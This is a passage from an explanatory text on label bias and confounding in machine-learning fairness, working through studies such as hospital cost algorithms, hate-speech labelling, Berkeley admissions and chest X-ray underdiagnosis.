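Guessing which group the errors harm is risky. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) found that arrest rates for assault and robbery were generally higher for White offenders than for Black offenders. One possible reason is that police put fewer resources into the least serious violent crimes against Black victims. A model trained on arrests for assault and robbery would therefore overstate the risk of White offenders relative to Black offenders. The size and direction of the difference in arrest rates depended on which crimes they included.

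### The arithmetic of flipped labels

Take people in one group who have the same features, and let p be their true probability of a positive outcome. Suppose clerks record a share f of the group's positives as negative and a share g of its negatives as positive, whatever the person's features. The recorded positives then consist of the true positives that the clerks left alone, (1 − f)p, and the negatives that they flipped, g(1 − p). With enough data the model learns

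learned probability = (1 − f)p + g(1 − p) = g + (1 − f − g)p.

The second row below uses f = 0.4 and g = 0. The third row repeats the earlier figures for lost files.

| True probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned when clerks flip 40% of repayers | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Learned when 4 in 7 repayers' files are lost | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1 |

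The two faults have similar effects on people who are unlikely to repay, but very different effects on people who almost certainly will. For someone who is sure to repay, flipped labels lower the learned probability by 40 percentage points, while lost files leave it unchanged. If the bank approves anyone above 0.5, an applicant needs a true probability above 0.7 with lost files and above 0.83 with flipped labels. If the bank requires 0.7, an applicant needs a true probability of about 0.84 with lost files, and no minority speaker can qualify with flipped labels because nobody's learned probability exceeds 0.6. Better features therefore protect people less against flipped labels than against lost files.

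Labeling harmless posts as abusive raises the model's lowest scores. If moderators mark a fifth of one group's harmless posts as abusive and make no other mistakes, a post from that group with no chance of being abusive gets a score of 0.2, and a post with a true probability of 0.1 gets 0.28.

The formula describes a straight line, so the order of people within the group stays the same as long as f and g add up to less than 1, but the order between groups changes. A minority speaker with a true probability of 0.9 gets 0.54 and falls below a majority speaker with 0.6. If the clerks made the same errors in both groups, the order between groups would also stay the same, and a bank that lends to its 100 best applicants would choose the same people. If errors depend on a feature, even the order within a group can change. For example, if clerks misread only handwritten files, the model would learn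 to mark down people with such files.

More data of the same kind does not correct the error. With 120 minority files, the bank in the original example records a repayment rate of 33%, with a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. With 12,000 files and the same clerks, it still records 33%, but the standard error falls to 0.43 points, so the bank becomes more certain of the wrong number. The bank could solve the formula for p if it knew f and g, but it cannot work out either one from the records alone.

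### Features that reveal the group

Withholding group membership from the model does not remove the penalty. Suppose majority and minority speakers with the same features both repay with probability p, but clerks wrongly record a share f of the minority speakers who repay as defaulters. If q is the share of minority speakers among people with those features, the model learns a repayment probability of p(1 − fq) instead of p.

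Let p be 0.7 and f be 0.4. If the groups are equally large and no feature helps predict language, q is 0.5 for everybody and the model predicts 0.56 for both groups. If postcode is added as a feature, the prediction falls to 0.45 in a postcode where 90% of people speak the minority language and rises to 0.67 where only 10% do. Postcode is a proxy feature, an input from which group membership can be guessed, and using it puts most of the penalty on minority speakers. The few majority speakers in the first postcode also receive the lower prediction. Later experiments measure how the strength of such proxies changes the harm.

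An extra feature can also improve predictions of the recorded outcome while worsening predictions of the true one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain how this happens with arrests. In a hypothetical version, two neighbourhoods have 100 residents each, and in each neighbourhood the same 50 residents commit an offence every year. Police arrest 80% of offenders in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second. The table covers the residents who were not arrested in the first year.

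| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with no arrest | 60 | 90 |
| Of these, offenders | 10 (17%) | 40 (44%) |
| Arrests among them in the second year | 8 (13%) | 8 (9%) |

A clean record is stronger evidence of innocence where police catch most offenders. Yet among the 150 people with clean records, a model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood gives residents of the heavily policed area the higher risk, 13% against 9%. Without neighbourhood, the model would give all 150 the same score, which at least would not rank the two groups in the wrong order. Past arrest is a collider here because both offending and policing cause it, so comparing people with equal records creates a negative association between policing and offending.

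Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. Leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are equal on the other features, it rises with the recorded outcome and falls with the true one, or the reverse. The rule requires the model's predictions to be linear in that feature. The developer can check how the feature relates to the recorded outcome, but not how it relates to the true outcome, which nobody observed. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more features holds.

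One study compared two models on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, using real rearrests as labels and simulated offences as the truth. The first model used age and number of past arrests, and the second also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The first model predicted offences better when the simulation assumed that people arrested in those areas offend less than others of the same age and record. The second did better when the simulation assumed that they offend more, by a large enough margin. The rearrest data could not show which assumption was right.

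### Health costs as a label for illness

The best-documented case of label bias comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that selects patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll those above the 55th.

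The program used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its inputs included diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Hospitals used the prediction as a measure of who needed care.

The researchers compared scores with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

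The program predicted costs well for both Black and White patients, so comparing its predictions with the recorded label would have revealed almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and costs were similarly close among the highest scores. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, transport, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. Lack of insurance does not explain the difference, because all the patients were insured.

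To isolate the label's effect, the researchers trained three new models with the same inputs and method, changing only the outcome each model predicted. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. Each row describes the 3% of patients that model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
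|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which a hospital that wants to cut spending might see as a loss.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores.

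The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, although the measure of improvement, the number of chronic conditions, resembled part of the new label. The count also omits undiagnosed conditions, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so the true gap in illness was probably larger.

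Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later used an artificial copy of these data to study what a developer could do with only the cost label. They trained one model to predict cost from all 150 inputs and another from the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past costs. At every programme size, using the second model to select patients enrolled more people who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

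### When a stand-in label is biased

Only some stand-ins create this problem. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses causal diagrams to identify which ones do. Its test of fairness, sufficiency, requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. Sufficiency is weaker than calibration, which also requires that average to equal the score.

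The criterion for an unbiased stand-in depends on where the stand-in sits in the diagram. Illness causes medical costs, so cost is downstream of the true outcome. A downstream stand-in is unbiased if group membership doesn't help predict it among people with the same true outcome. Any path from group to stand-in that doesn't pass through the true outcome makes the stand-in biased, whether the path is direct or runs through a hidden common cause. Cost is biased because equally ill Black and White patients generate different bills. The bank's stand-in is biased because its clerks treated equally reliable borrowers differently.

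An upstream stand-in is a cause of the true outcome. A hospital might predict high blood pressure because it wants to prevent strokes. This stand-in is unbiased if people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of stroke in every group. If one group has less access to emergency care or treatment, the label is biased even if every blood pressure reading is correct.

Mhasawade and colleagues then worked out what a sufficiency test on the stand-in reveals about the true outcome.

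| Stand-in | Inference about the true outcome | Needs further assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream, unbiased | A model that fails on the stand-in also fails on the truth | No |
| Downstream, biased | A model that passes on the stand-in fails on the truth | Yes |
| Upstream, unbiased | A model that passes on the stand-in also passes on the truth | No |
| Upstream, biased | A model that passes on the stand-in fails on the truth | Yes |

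The further assumptions are roughly that effects in the diagram do not cancel out or disappear among people with the same score. The researchers left stating these assumptions exactly to future work. Even an unbiased downstream stand-in can miss a real failure if it is noisy enough, so passing a test on it is weaker evidence than failing one.

They checked these results with four simulations of 10,000 cases each, training on half the cases and testing on the rest. The models used both the features and group membership. In all four, a model trained on a biased stand-in failed the sufficiency test on the true outcome. Models trained on the true outcome passed the test when it used unbiased stand-ins and failed when it used biased ones. When the same failure appeared on two unbiased stand-ins, it looked smaller on the noisier one. The simulated data came from the diagrams, so the agreement supports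 the reasoning but does not show that real labels fit any particular diagram.

Using an artificial copy of the hospital data, Mhasawade and colleagues trained a cost model without race as an input. At the same score, White patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who trusted the cost label might add race to the inputs to close the gap in cost. When the researchers did this, costs became equal at the 55th percentile, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. With race as an input, the model's predictions reflected the lower spending on Black patients, so their scores were lower.

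Applying the criterion requires either a trustworthy diagram or at least one stand-in known to be unbiased. Mhasawade and colleagues assumed that the count of chronic conditions was unbiased, and they describe detecting a biased label without such help as an open question.

### Offensive tweets and African American English

Labels for offensive language come from human judgement. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined such labels for text in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans though not unique to them, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Perspective, a publicly available tool that scores how toxic a text is, gave "I saw him yesterday" 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

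The researchers studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which paid online workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly labelled as offensive 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The second classifier's corresponding error rates for "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. The classifiers' only input was the text, so the words served as proxy features. The first classifier was nonetheless more accurate overall on African American English (94%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), so a developer who compared only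 accuracy would have concluded that it favoured African American English.

On other collections of tweets, the classifiers labeled tweets in African American English offensive or abusive more than twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. Tweets by self-identified African American users were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive" as tweets by white users.

These figures alone do not show that the labels were wrong. The smaller collection began with a search for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, so it may contain an unusual selection of tweets in each dialect. The false positive rates are also calculated on the assumption that the workers' labels are correct. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than another, and acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

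Their experiment avoids the sampling problem by using the same 1,351 tweets in every condition. They collected five new judgements of each tweet per condition, using different workers each time. The control group saw only the text. A second group also saw the estimated dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group was prompted to consider the author's likely race directly.

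| African American English tweets judged offensive ("yes") | Text only | Told of dialect | Prompted about race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only the prompt about race significantly lowered their ratings of whether it offended them personally. The tweets were the same in every condition, so sampling cannot explain the change, and labelling must account for at least part of the association between dialect and offensiveness.

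The experiment doesn't establish which ratings were right. Workers may have rated more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, and 75% of them described themselves as white. Sap and colleagues also did not report training a classifier on the new labels, so the paper doesn't show whether those labels would improve a model.

One way to judge raters is to compare them with an expert. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook did this with signal detection theory, a psychological model of decisions under uncertainty. In this model, a reviewer forms an impression of how strongly a post seems to break the rules and flags the post if that impression passes a threshold. The model uses the reviewer's two error rates, which correspond to f and g, to estimate the threshold and how well the reviewer can tell good posts from bad.

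Suppose a tenth of posts from each of two groups break the rules. For the first group, reviewers miss 20% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of harmless posts. For the second, they miss 10% and wrongly flag 20%. Under the model, reviewers can tell violations from harmless posts equally well in both groups, but they flag a post from the first group once the chance of a violation reaches about 15%, and one from the second at about 7%. If reviewers instead made more errors of both kinds for the second group, the reason might be that they don't understand its posts. Bakalar and colleagues caution that the posts could also be harder to judge, or the reviewers could care less about getting them right.

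### Labels with no truth behind them

All of this assumes that each example has a correct label. An expert can say whether a post breaks a written rule, but people may disagree about whether a joke is offensive or an employee is good without either side being wrong. If there is no correct label, f and g have no meaning, and "label bias" may only mean labels that the critic dislikes.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply ideas from the social sciences, which have long measured things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. They call such a thing a construct and distinguish it from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into data. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, operationalises reoffending as a new arrest within two years. A critic can examine the link between arrests and reoffending without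 knowing who reoffended.

Some of the checks test reliability, which means that repeated measurements of an unchanged thing agree. In one case that Jacobs and Wallach cite, a teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Reliability checks expose random error but can miss systematic error. For example, they would not detect that clerks were misreading files if the clerks misread the same files in the same way every time.

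Validity concerns whether the procedure measures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of it, and several apply directly to labels:

- **Content validity:** does the label cover the construct and leave out other things? Cost reflects access to care as well as illness.
- **Convergent validity:** does it agree with other, well-tested measures? Agreement with another arrest-based score would give COMPAS false support, because both could share the same fault.
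- **Discriminant validity:** does it also pick up some other construct? Black patients were rarer among those selected for care than their health would suggest.
- **Predictive validity:** does it predict related facts that did not go into it? Black and White patients with similar costs had different health.

The hospital study shows that this can work without a perfect measure of the truth. Nobody had a definitive measure of "need", but chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood tests all supported the same conclusion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' answers.

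When people disagree about what a concept means, Jacobs and Wallach ask developers to state which meaning they intend to measure. In the control condition of the tweet experiment, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone but that only 26.9% offended them personally, so the choice of question changed the label. If a platform wants to know what speakers of the dialect find offensive, ratings from mostly white workers can be wrong, and a survey of those speakers could show by how much. If it wants to know what could offend someone, many of the same ratings may be right. Better labelling cannot then settle the dispute over whether the platform should remove posts on that basis.

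The reply is less convincing for what they call consequential validity, the social effects of using a measurement. An accurate measurement can have bad consequences, and a critic who calls it invalid for that reason brings the dispute about values back into measurement. Bakalar and colleagues separate values from measurement by treating the choice of label as a matter of product and policy design, and reserving "label bias" for errors in applying a rule already chosen. Under their definition, the hospital program's cost label would not count as label bias, although replacing it removed most of the measured gap.

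## Confounding, when groups differ for other reasons

A bank with complete files and correct labels can still find that one group repays less often than another. In the earlier example, minority speakers repaid less often because more of them lived in the poor south. The records describe this gap accurately, so collecting more files or checking the labels would not close it. Whether the gap is unfair depends on how it arose and which decision people want to judge.

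### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known example comes from the University of California, Berkeley. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications for autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. If it had admitted both sexes at the same rate, 277 more women would have got in.

Individual departments made most of these decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible for the shortfall of women. Of the 85 departments they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26. Six had admitted significantly fewer men, with a combined shortfall of 64. These results did not seem to explain the overall shortfall of 277 women.

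This was because men and women applied to different departments. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted more women tended to admit a smaller share of all their applicants. The researchers then calculated that the departments would have admitted 1,433 women in total if each had treated both sexes alike. The departments actually admitted 1,493.

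The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page drawn from a statistics textbook, gives figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
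| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. A companion page from the University of Pennsylvania recalculates the overall admission rates as if men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions, which gives 39% for men and 43% for women. Almost all of the women's lead comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. In the other five departments, the differences roughly cancel out.

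### What adjusting for department settles

Comparing men and women within departments helps show whether admissions committees favoured men. Bickel and colleagues found little sign that they did, but this conclusion depends on their stated assumption that the men and women applying to a given discipline were equally qualified. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a department, 60 of the women and 40 of the men are qualified, and the department admits 40 qualified people of each sex. The admission rates are equal, but the department has rejected 20 qualified women and no qualified men.

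Totals across departments can also hide discrimination. If one department admits 50 too few women and another admits 50 too many, the campus total looks fair even though neither department is fair.

The comparison also doesn't explain why women applied where they did. Departments that were easier to get into tended to require more mathematics, and fewer women had the preparation. Bickel and colleagues concluded that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields with worse job prospects. Someone who wants to know whether women had the same chance of a graduate education as men might count the choice of department as part of the unfairness. A university that paid for more places in English would admit more women without any committee changing how it judged applicants.

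Strictly speaking, department is a mediator here, meaning an intermediate step, because sex influences which department people choose and the department then affects their chances (sex → department → admission). It is not a confounder, because it does not affect anyone's sex. The calculation is the same for both, but adjusting for a confounder removes an association that group membership did not produce, while adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect of group membership itself. The bank's regions could be either. If minority speakers live in the south because northern landlords refused to rent to them, region is a mediator, and a comparison within regions leaves out the harm the landlords did.

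### Four ways in which groups can differ

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out how each kind of difference between groups affects a model's performance. They assumed that accurate predictions for every group serve fairness, and began with data that represent the target population and have correct labels.

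In some of their diagrams, the features cause the outcome, as income affects whether someone repays a loan. In the others, the outcome causes the features, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray.

| Name | Direction | What differs between groups | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features → outcome | How common each feature is | Chance of the outcome, given the features |
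| Outcome shift | Features → outcome | Chance of the outcome, given the features | How common each feature is |
| Label shift | Outcome → features | Base rate | Features of people with the same outcome |
| Presentation shift | Outcome → features | Features of people with the same outcome | Base rate |

The bank's regions are a case of covariate shift, because within each region people repay equally often whichever language they speak. If minority speakers repaid less often than majority speakers from the same region, perhaps because their jobs were less secure and the bank did not record this, that would be outcome shift. A disease that is more common in one group but looks the same on both groups' X-rays produces label shift. If it is equally common in both groups but looks different, the result is presentation shift. Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once.

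Pfohl and colleagues considered the best possible predictor, one that returns the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. Even this predictor is not guaranteed to perform equally well in every group under any of the diagrams. Suppose 95% of northerners and 55% of southerners repay, whatever their language. A bank that knows only the region makes the fewest mistakes by predicting that everyone will repay. It is right about 75% of majority speakers, half of whom live in the south, but only 62% of minority speakers, five sixths of whom live there. More data would not help, because southerners are harder to predict from region alone.

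Some fairness tests, including sufficiency and separation, hold under particular diagrams. Sufficiency requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome in every group. Separation requires people with the same true outcome to receive the same distribution of scores in every group, which implies equalized odds. The table shows the diagrams under which the best possible predictor is sure to pass each test.

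| | Sufficiency, without group as an input | Sufficiency, with group | Separation, without group | Separation, with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |

The two tests can give different results under label shift. Suppose a sign on an X-ray appears in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in both groups, but half of the first group is ill and only a tenth of the second. A model that uses only the X-ray and flags everyone with the sign has a true positive rate of 80% in each group, but 89% of the patients it flags in the first group are ill, compared with 47% in the second. A model that also uses group membership, and flags anyone more likely than not to be ill, flags nobody in the second group. It makes slightly fewer mistakes overall,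 but its true positive rates are 80% in the first group and zero in the second.

### Comparing groups at equal features

When groups have different features, an analyst can ask how the model would perform on the whole population if that population had the same mix of features as one group. To match the mix among minority speakers, Pfohl and colleagues weight each person by the share of minority speakers among people with the same features. The analyst then compares the model's weighted performance on everyone with its unweighted performance on minority speakers.

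In the bank's original data, where three quarters of northerners and a quarter of southerners repay, the model approves northerners and rejects southerners. Of the 80 borrowers from the north, 20 speak the minority language, so each northerner gets a weight of 0.25. Of the 160 borrowers from the south, 100 speak it, so each southerner gets a weight of 0.625.

| | Repayers from the north (approved) | Repayers from the south (rejected) | True positive rate |
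|---|---|---|---|
| Minority speakers | 15 | 25 | 37.5% |
| Everyone, unweighted | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone, weighted to resemble the minority | 15 | 25 | 37.5% |

The 22.5-point difference between the minority and the whole population disappears. Weighting everyone to resemble majority speakers gives 75%, which again matches that group's own rate. The difference in where people live therefore accounts for the whole equal opportunity gap.

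The gap would remain under outcome shift. If only half of the minority speakers in the north repaid, the true positive rate for minority speakers would be about 29%, compared with 35% for the weighted population. A remaining gap is evidence that people with the same recorded features have different chances of repaying in the two groups.

An analyst can also match groups on the true outcome or the model's score instead of on features. Matching on the true outcome removes performance gaps under label shift if the model does not use group membership. Matching on the score amounts to a test of sufficiency. The direction of the weighting also matters, because weighting minority speakers to resemble everyone requires dividing by the minority's share, and where that share is tiny, a few people can dominate the result.

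A bad model can pass this comparison. If the bank approved only southerners, it would find 62.5% of minority repayers, the same figure as for the weighted population, but it would be lending to the wrong people. Pfohl and colleagues warn that weighting by features therefore can't separate gaps that come from a poorly fitted model from those that come from the population.

The comparison also fails when nearly everyone with a given set of features belongs to one group. The weighted population then consists of the same people as the group itself, so any gap will vanish whatever caused it. A gap caused by clerks' errors would look as harmless as one caused by a difference in region. Adding more features to make a comparison fairer can cause this problem.

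### Tests on census data and on selected samples

Pfohl and colleagues tried their methods on simulated data that followed each diagram, and the results generally agreed with the theory. They then used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018 for two prediction tasks, grouping people by race and ethnicity.

One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000. The share who did ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among White people. Adding race and ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions only slightly, and weighting by features accounted for much of the difference in performance between groups. These data therefore come fairly close to covariate shift.

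The other task was to predict whether someone on a low income had public health insurance. Here, knowing race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in features did not generally explain the performance gaps. People with similar records evidently differed in ways the records didn't capture. The analysis doesn't identify those differences, because nobody knows the true diagram for these data.

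The income task also included a case of poor fit. The model failed the sufficiency test for a combined group of Native American and Pacific Islander people, who made up less than 1% of the sample. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. In theory either change should have been enough, so the first model may have learned too little about such a small group.

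All these comparisons assume that the evaluation data represent the target population, and Pfohl and colleagues also examined cases where they do not. If selection depends on features or group, the best predictor that uses both is again correct. If it depends only on the outcome, that predictor's probabilities are wrong in the same way in every group, so sufficiency still holds. If it depends on both group and outcome, as with the bank's lost files, sufficiency can fail in the population even though it holds in the sample.

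One of their simulations kept 80% of the negative cases in both groups, but half of the positive cases in the first group and a quarter in the second. By the odds formula for selection on the outcome, a score of 50% learned from this sample corresponds to a true probability of 62% in the first group and 76% in the second. In each group, half of the sampled people with that score are positive, so a developer who tested the model on this sample would find nothing wrong. Matching groups on the score would not expose the problem either, so the developer needs to know something about how cases went missing.

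### The dispute over chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on 707,626 chest X-rays from three public collections. One label was "no finding", meaning no recorded disease. They measured underdiagnosis as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labeled "no finding".

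In an image collection from a Boston hospital, underdiagnosis was more common among female patients, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. Women and younger patients also had higher rates in a collection from Stanford. In the third collection, from a research hospital that selects patients who have illnesses it is studying, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, though there were few images of the oldest patients.

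Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, where the models predict disease in patients recorded as healthy. Random noise would have raised both error rates. The researchers concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing disadvantaged groups and, since the labels came from radiologists' reports, might be amplifying doctors' tendency to do the same.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that ordinary differences between the groups could produce the same pattern. In the Stanford collection, 7–9% of women over 40 were labelled "no finding", compared with 14–21% of women under 40. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that because the original study used a single cut-off for everyone, differences in age and disease rates would push the two kinds of error in opposite directions.

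A difference in disease rates alone does not explain a gap in error rates. Pfohl and colleagues show that under pure label shift, a model that uses only the image has the same error rates in every group. The objection also requires the images to reveal something about who the patient is, or the mix of diseases to differ between groups. Both are plausible. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, and they found that their own models missed some diseases more often than others. A model that can detect that a patient is young can learn that young patients are usually healthier, and will then predict disease in them only when the signs are stronger.

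Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the test data, which came from a random split of the same collections as the training data. Suppose 100 women are ill and doctors have recorded 20 of them as healthy. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes would match every label, while one that correctly recognises all 100 as ill would appear to make 20 errors. Researchers can interpret a gap as real underdiagnosis only if they trust the test labels. But the training labels came from the same source, so researchers would have to trust those too, and then the models could not have learned underdiagnosis from them.

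This is a strong argument against relying on the test set, but it does not explain the gap that the study found. In the example, the accurate model's 20 apparent errors would count as overdiagnosis, but the study found less overdiagnosis in the disadvantaged groups than in others. That pattern makes sense if those groups were really healthier, or if doctors had more often recorded them as healthy. Either cause would make a model more likely to predict "no finding" for them, and both can produce identical data.

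Other weaknesses in the data make the gap harder to interpret. Software extracted the labels from the written reports. When its "no finding" labels in the Stanford collection were compared with radiologists' own, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was as low as 0.76. The Boston hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so comparisons by race or insurance leave out roughly 100,000 images of other patients.

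According to a news report on the exchange (Lee 2022, *Diagnosis*), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several of these points, including those about disease rates, biased training data and automatic labelling. They maintained that developers must deal with biases in the data sets before hospitals use such models. Their original paper also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease rates differ, because a patient whose illness the model misses waits longer for care whatever the reason. That is a good reason to measure the gap in underdiagnosis rates, but it doesn't help a developer choose between adjusting the cut-off, which could be enough if the groups really differ in health, and having experts relabel the images, which Bernhardt and colleagues consider the most effective remedy for systematic mislabelling.

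Researchers still use the same measure. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tests a newer kind of model that learns from images and text together, and reports a difference of around 20 percentage points in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The objection about disease rates is especially strong for groups so far apart in age.

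### Whether group membership can be a cause

The discussion of Berkeley treated sex as affecting which department people choose. Hernán and Robins would ask what intervention on sex this effect refers to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object for a different reason.

Causal diagrams normally assume modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a mechanism that someone could in principle change without disturbing the others. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's diagram of the Berkeley case, sex affects admission both directly and through the applicant's choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst imagines that everyone applies to mathematics and compares admissions if they all put "male" on the form with admissions if they all put "female".

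Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this treats sex as a bodily trait that exists by itself and causes social facts, such as which subjects women study. In their view, many of those facts are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society. Similarly, the authority to give orders is part of being a general rather than an effect of it. Removing all the social facts to find the effect of sex alone also removes what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

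One proposal is to replace causal diagrams with diagrams of what makes up a social group. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that an analyst could convert an existing causal diagram into one of these and use it to debate which practices are discriminatory. Such a diagram could improve that debate, but it is not meant to predict which error rates will differ between groups.

Pearl and others hold that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. This answers the objection that changing someone's sex or race is impossible, but not the objection from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who deny that such a category is separate from its supposed effects.

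Pfohl and colleagues avoid the issue by using diagrams that connect group membership to the features and the outcome through unmeasured shared causes, rather than treating it as a direct cause of either. A history of segregation, for example, might influence both how officials classify a person by race and how much that person earns. An analyst can use such a diagram to work out which differences in performance to expect, and can run a weighted evaluation, without claiming to know what would happen if someone's race changed.

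Accusing a Berkeley department of discrimination means claiming that it would have treated an applicant differently had she been a man. This approach cannot express that claim, because its diagram has no arrow from sex to admission. The approach also suits some groups better than others. It is hard to think of anything that causes both a person's sex and their choice of department, so the link between them in the diagram does little more than record that they are correlated.

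It also doesn't determine which features the groups should share in a fair comparison. If being steered towards crowded fields was part of being a woman applying to Berkeley in 1973, comparing men and women within the same department leaves out some of the disadvantage.

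## Experiments that add a known bias to clean data

In most data sets, nobody knows which labels are wrong or who is missing, so nobody can measure how much those faults harmed a model. Some researchers therefore take a data set, treat it as correct, and damage a copy in one known way, for example by changing a fifth of one group's positive labels to negative. They train one model on each version and test both against the original labels. They can also see what a developer with only the damaged copy would have measured.

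The two formulas from earlier sections predict that selection on the outcome will do little harm to people almost certain to be positive, whereas flipping positive labels will harm them most. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) proves versions of both formulas, assuming that the bias depends only on a person's group and true label. Removing people at random should only make predictions less precise, as long as the model has each person's group as an input.

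### Six metrics on four versions of one data set

*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld and Mammo, 2018) describes an early experiment of this kind, which tested metrics rather than models. It started with records of 129,993 people in the United States, each scored from 0 to 1 on how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as positive, 54% of the white people and 12% of the Black people were positive.

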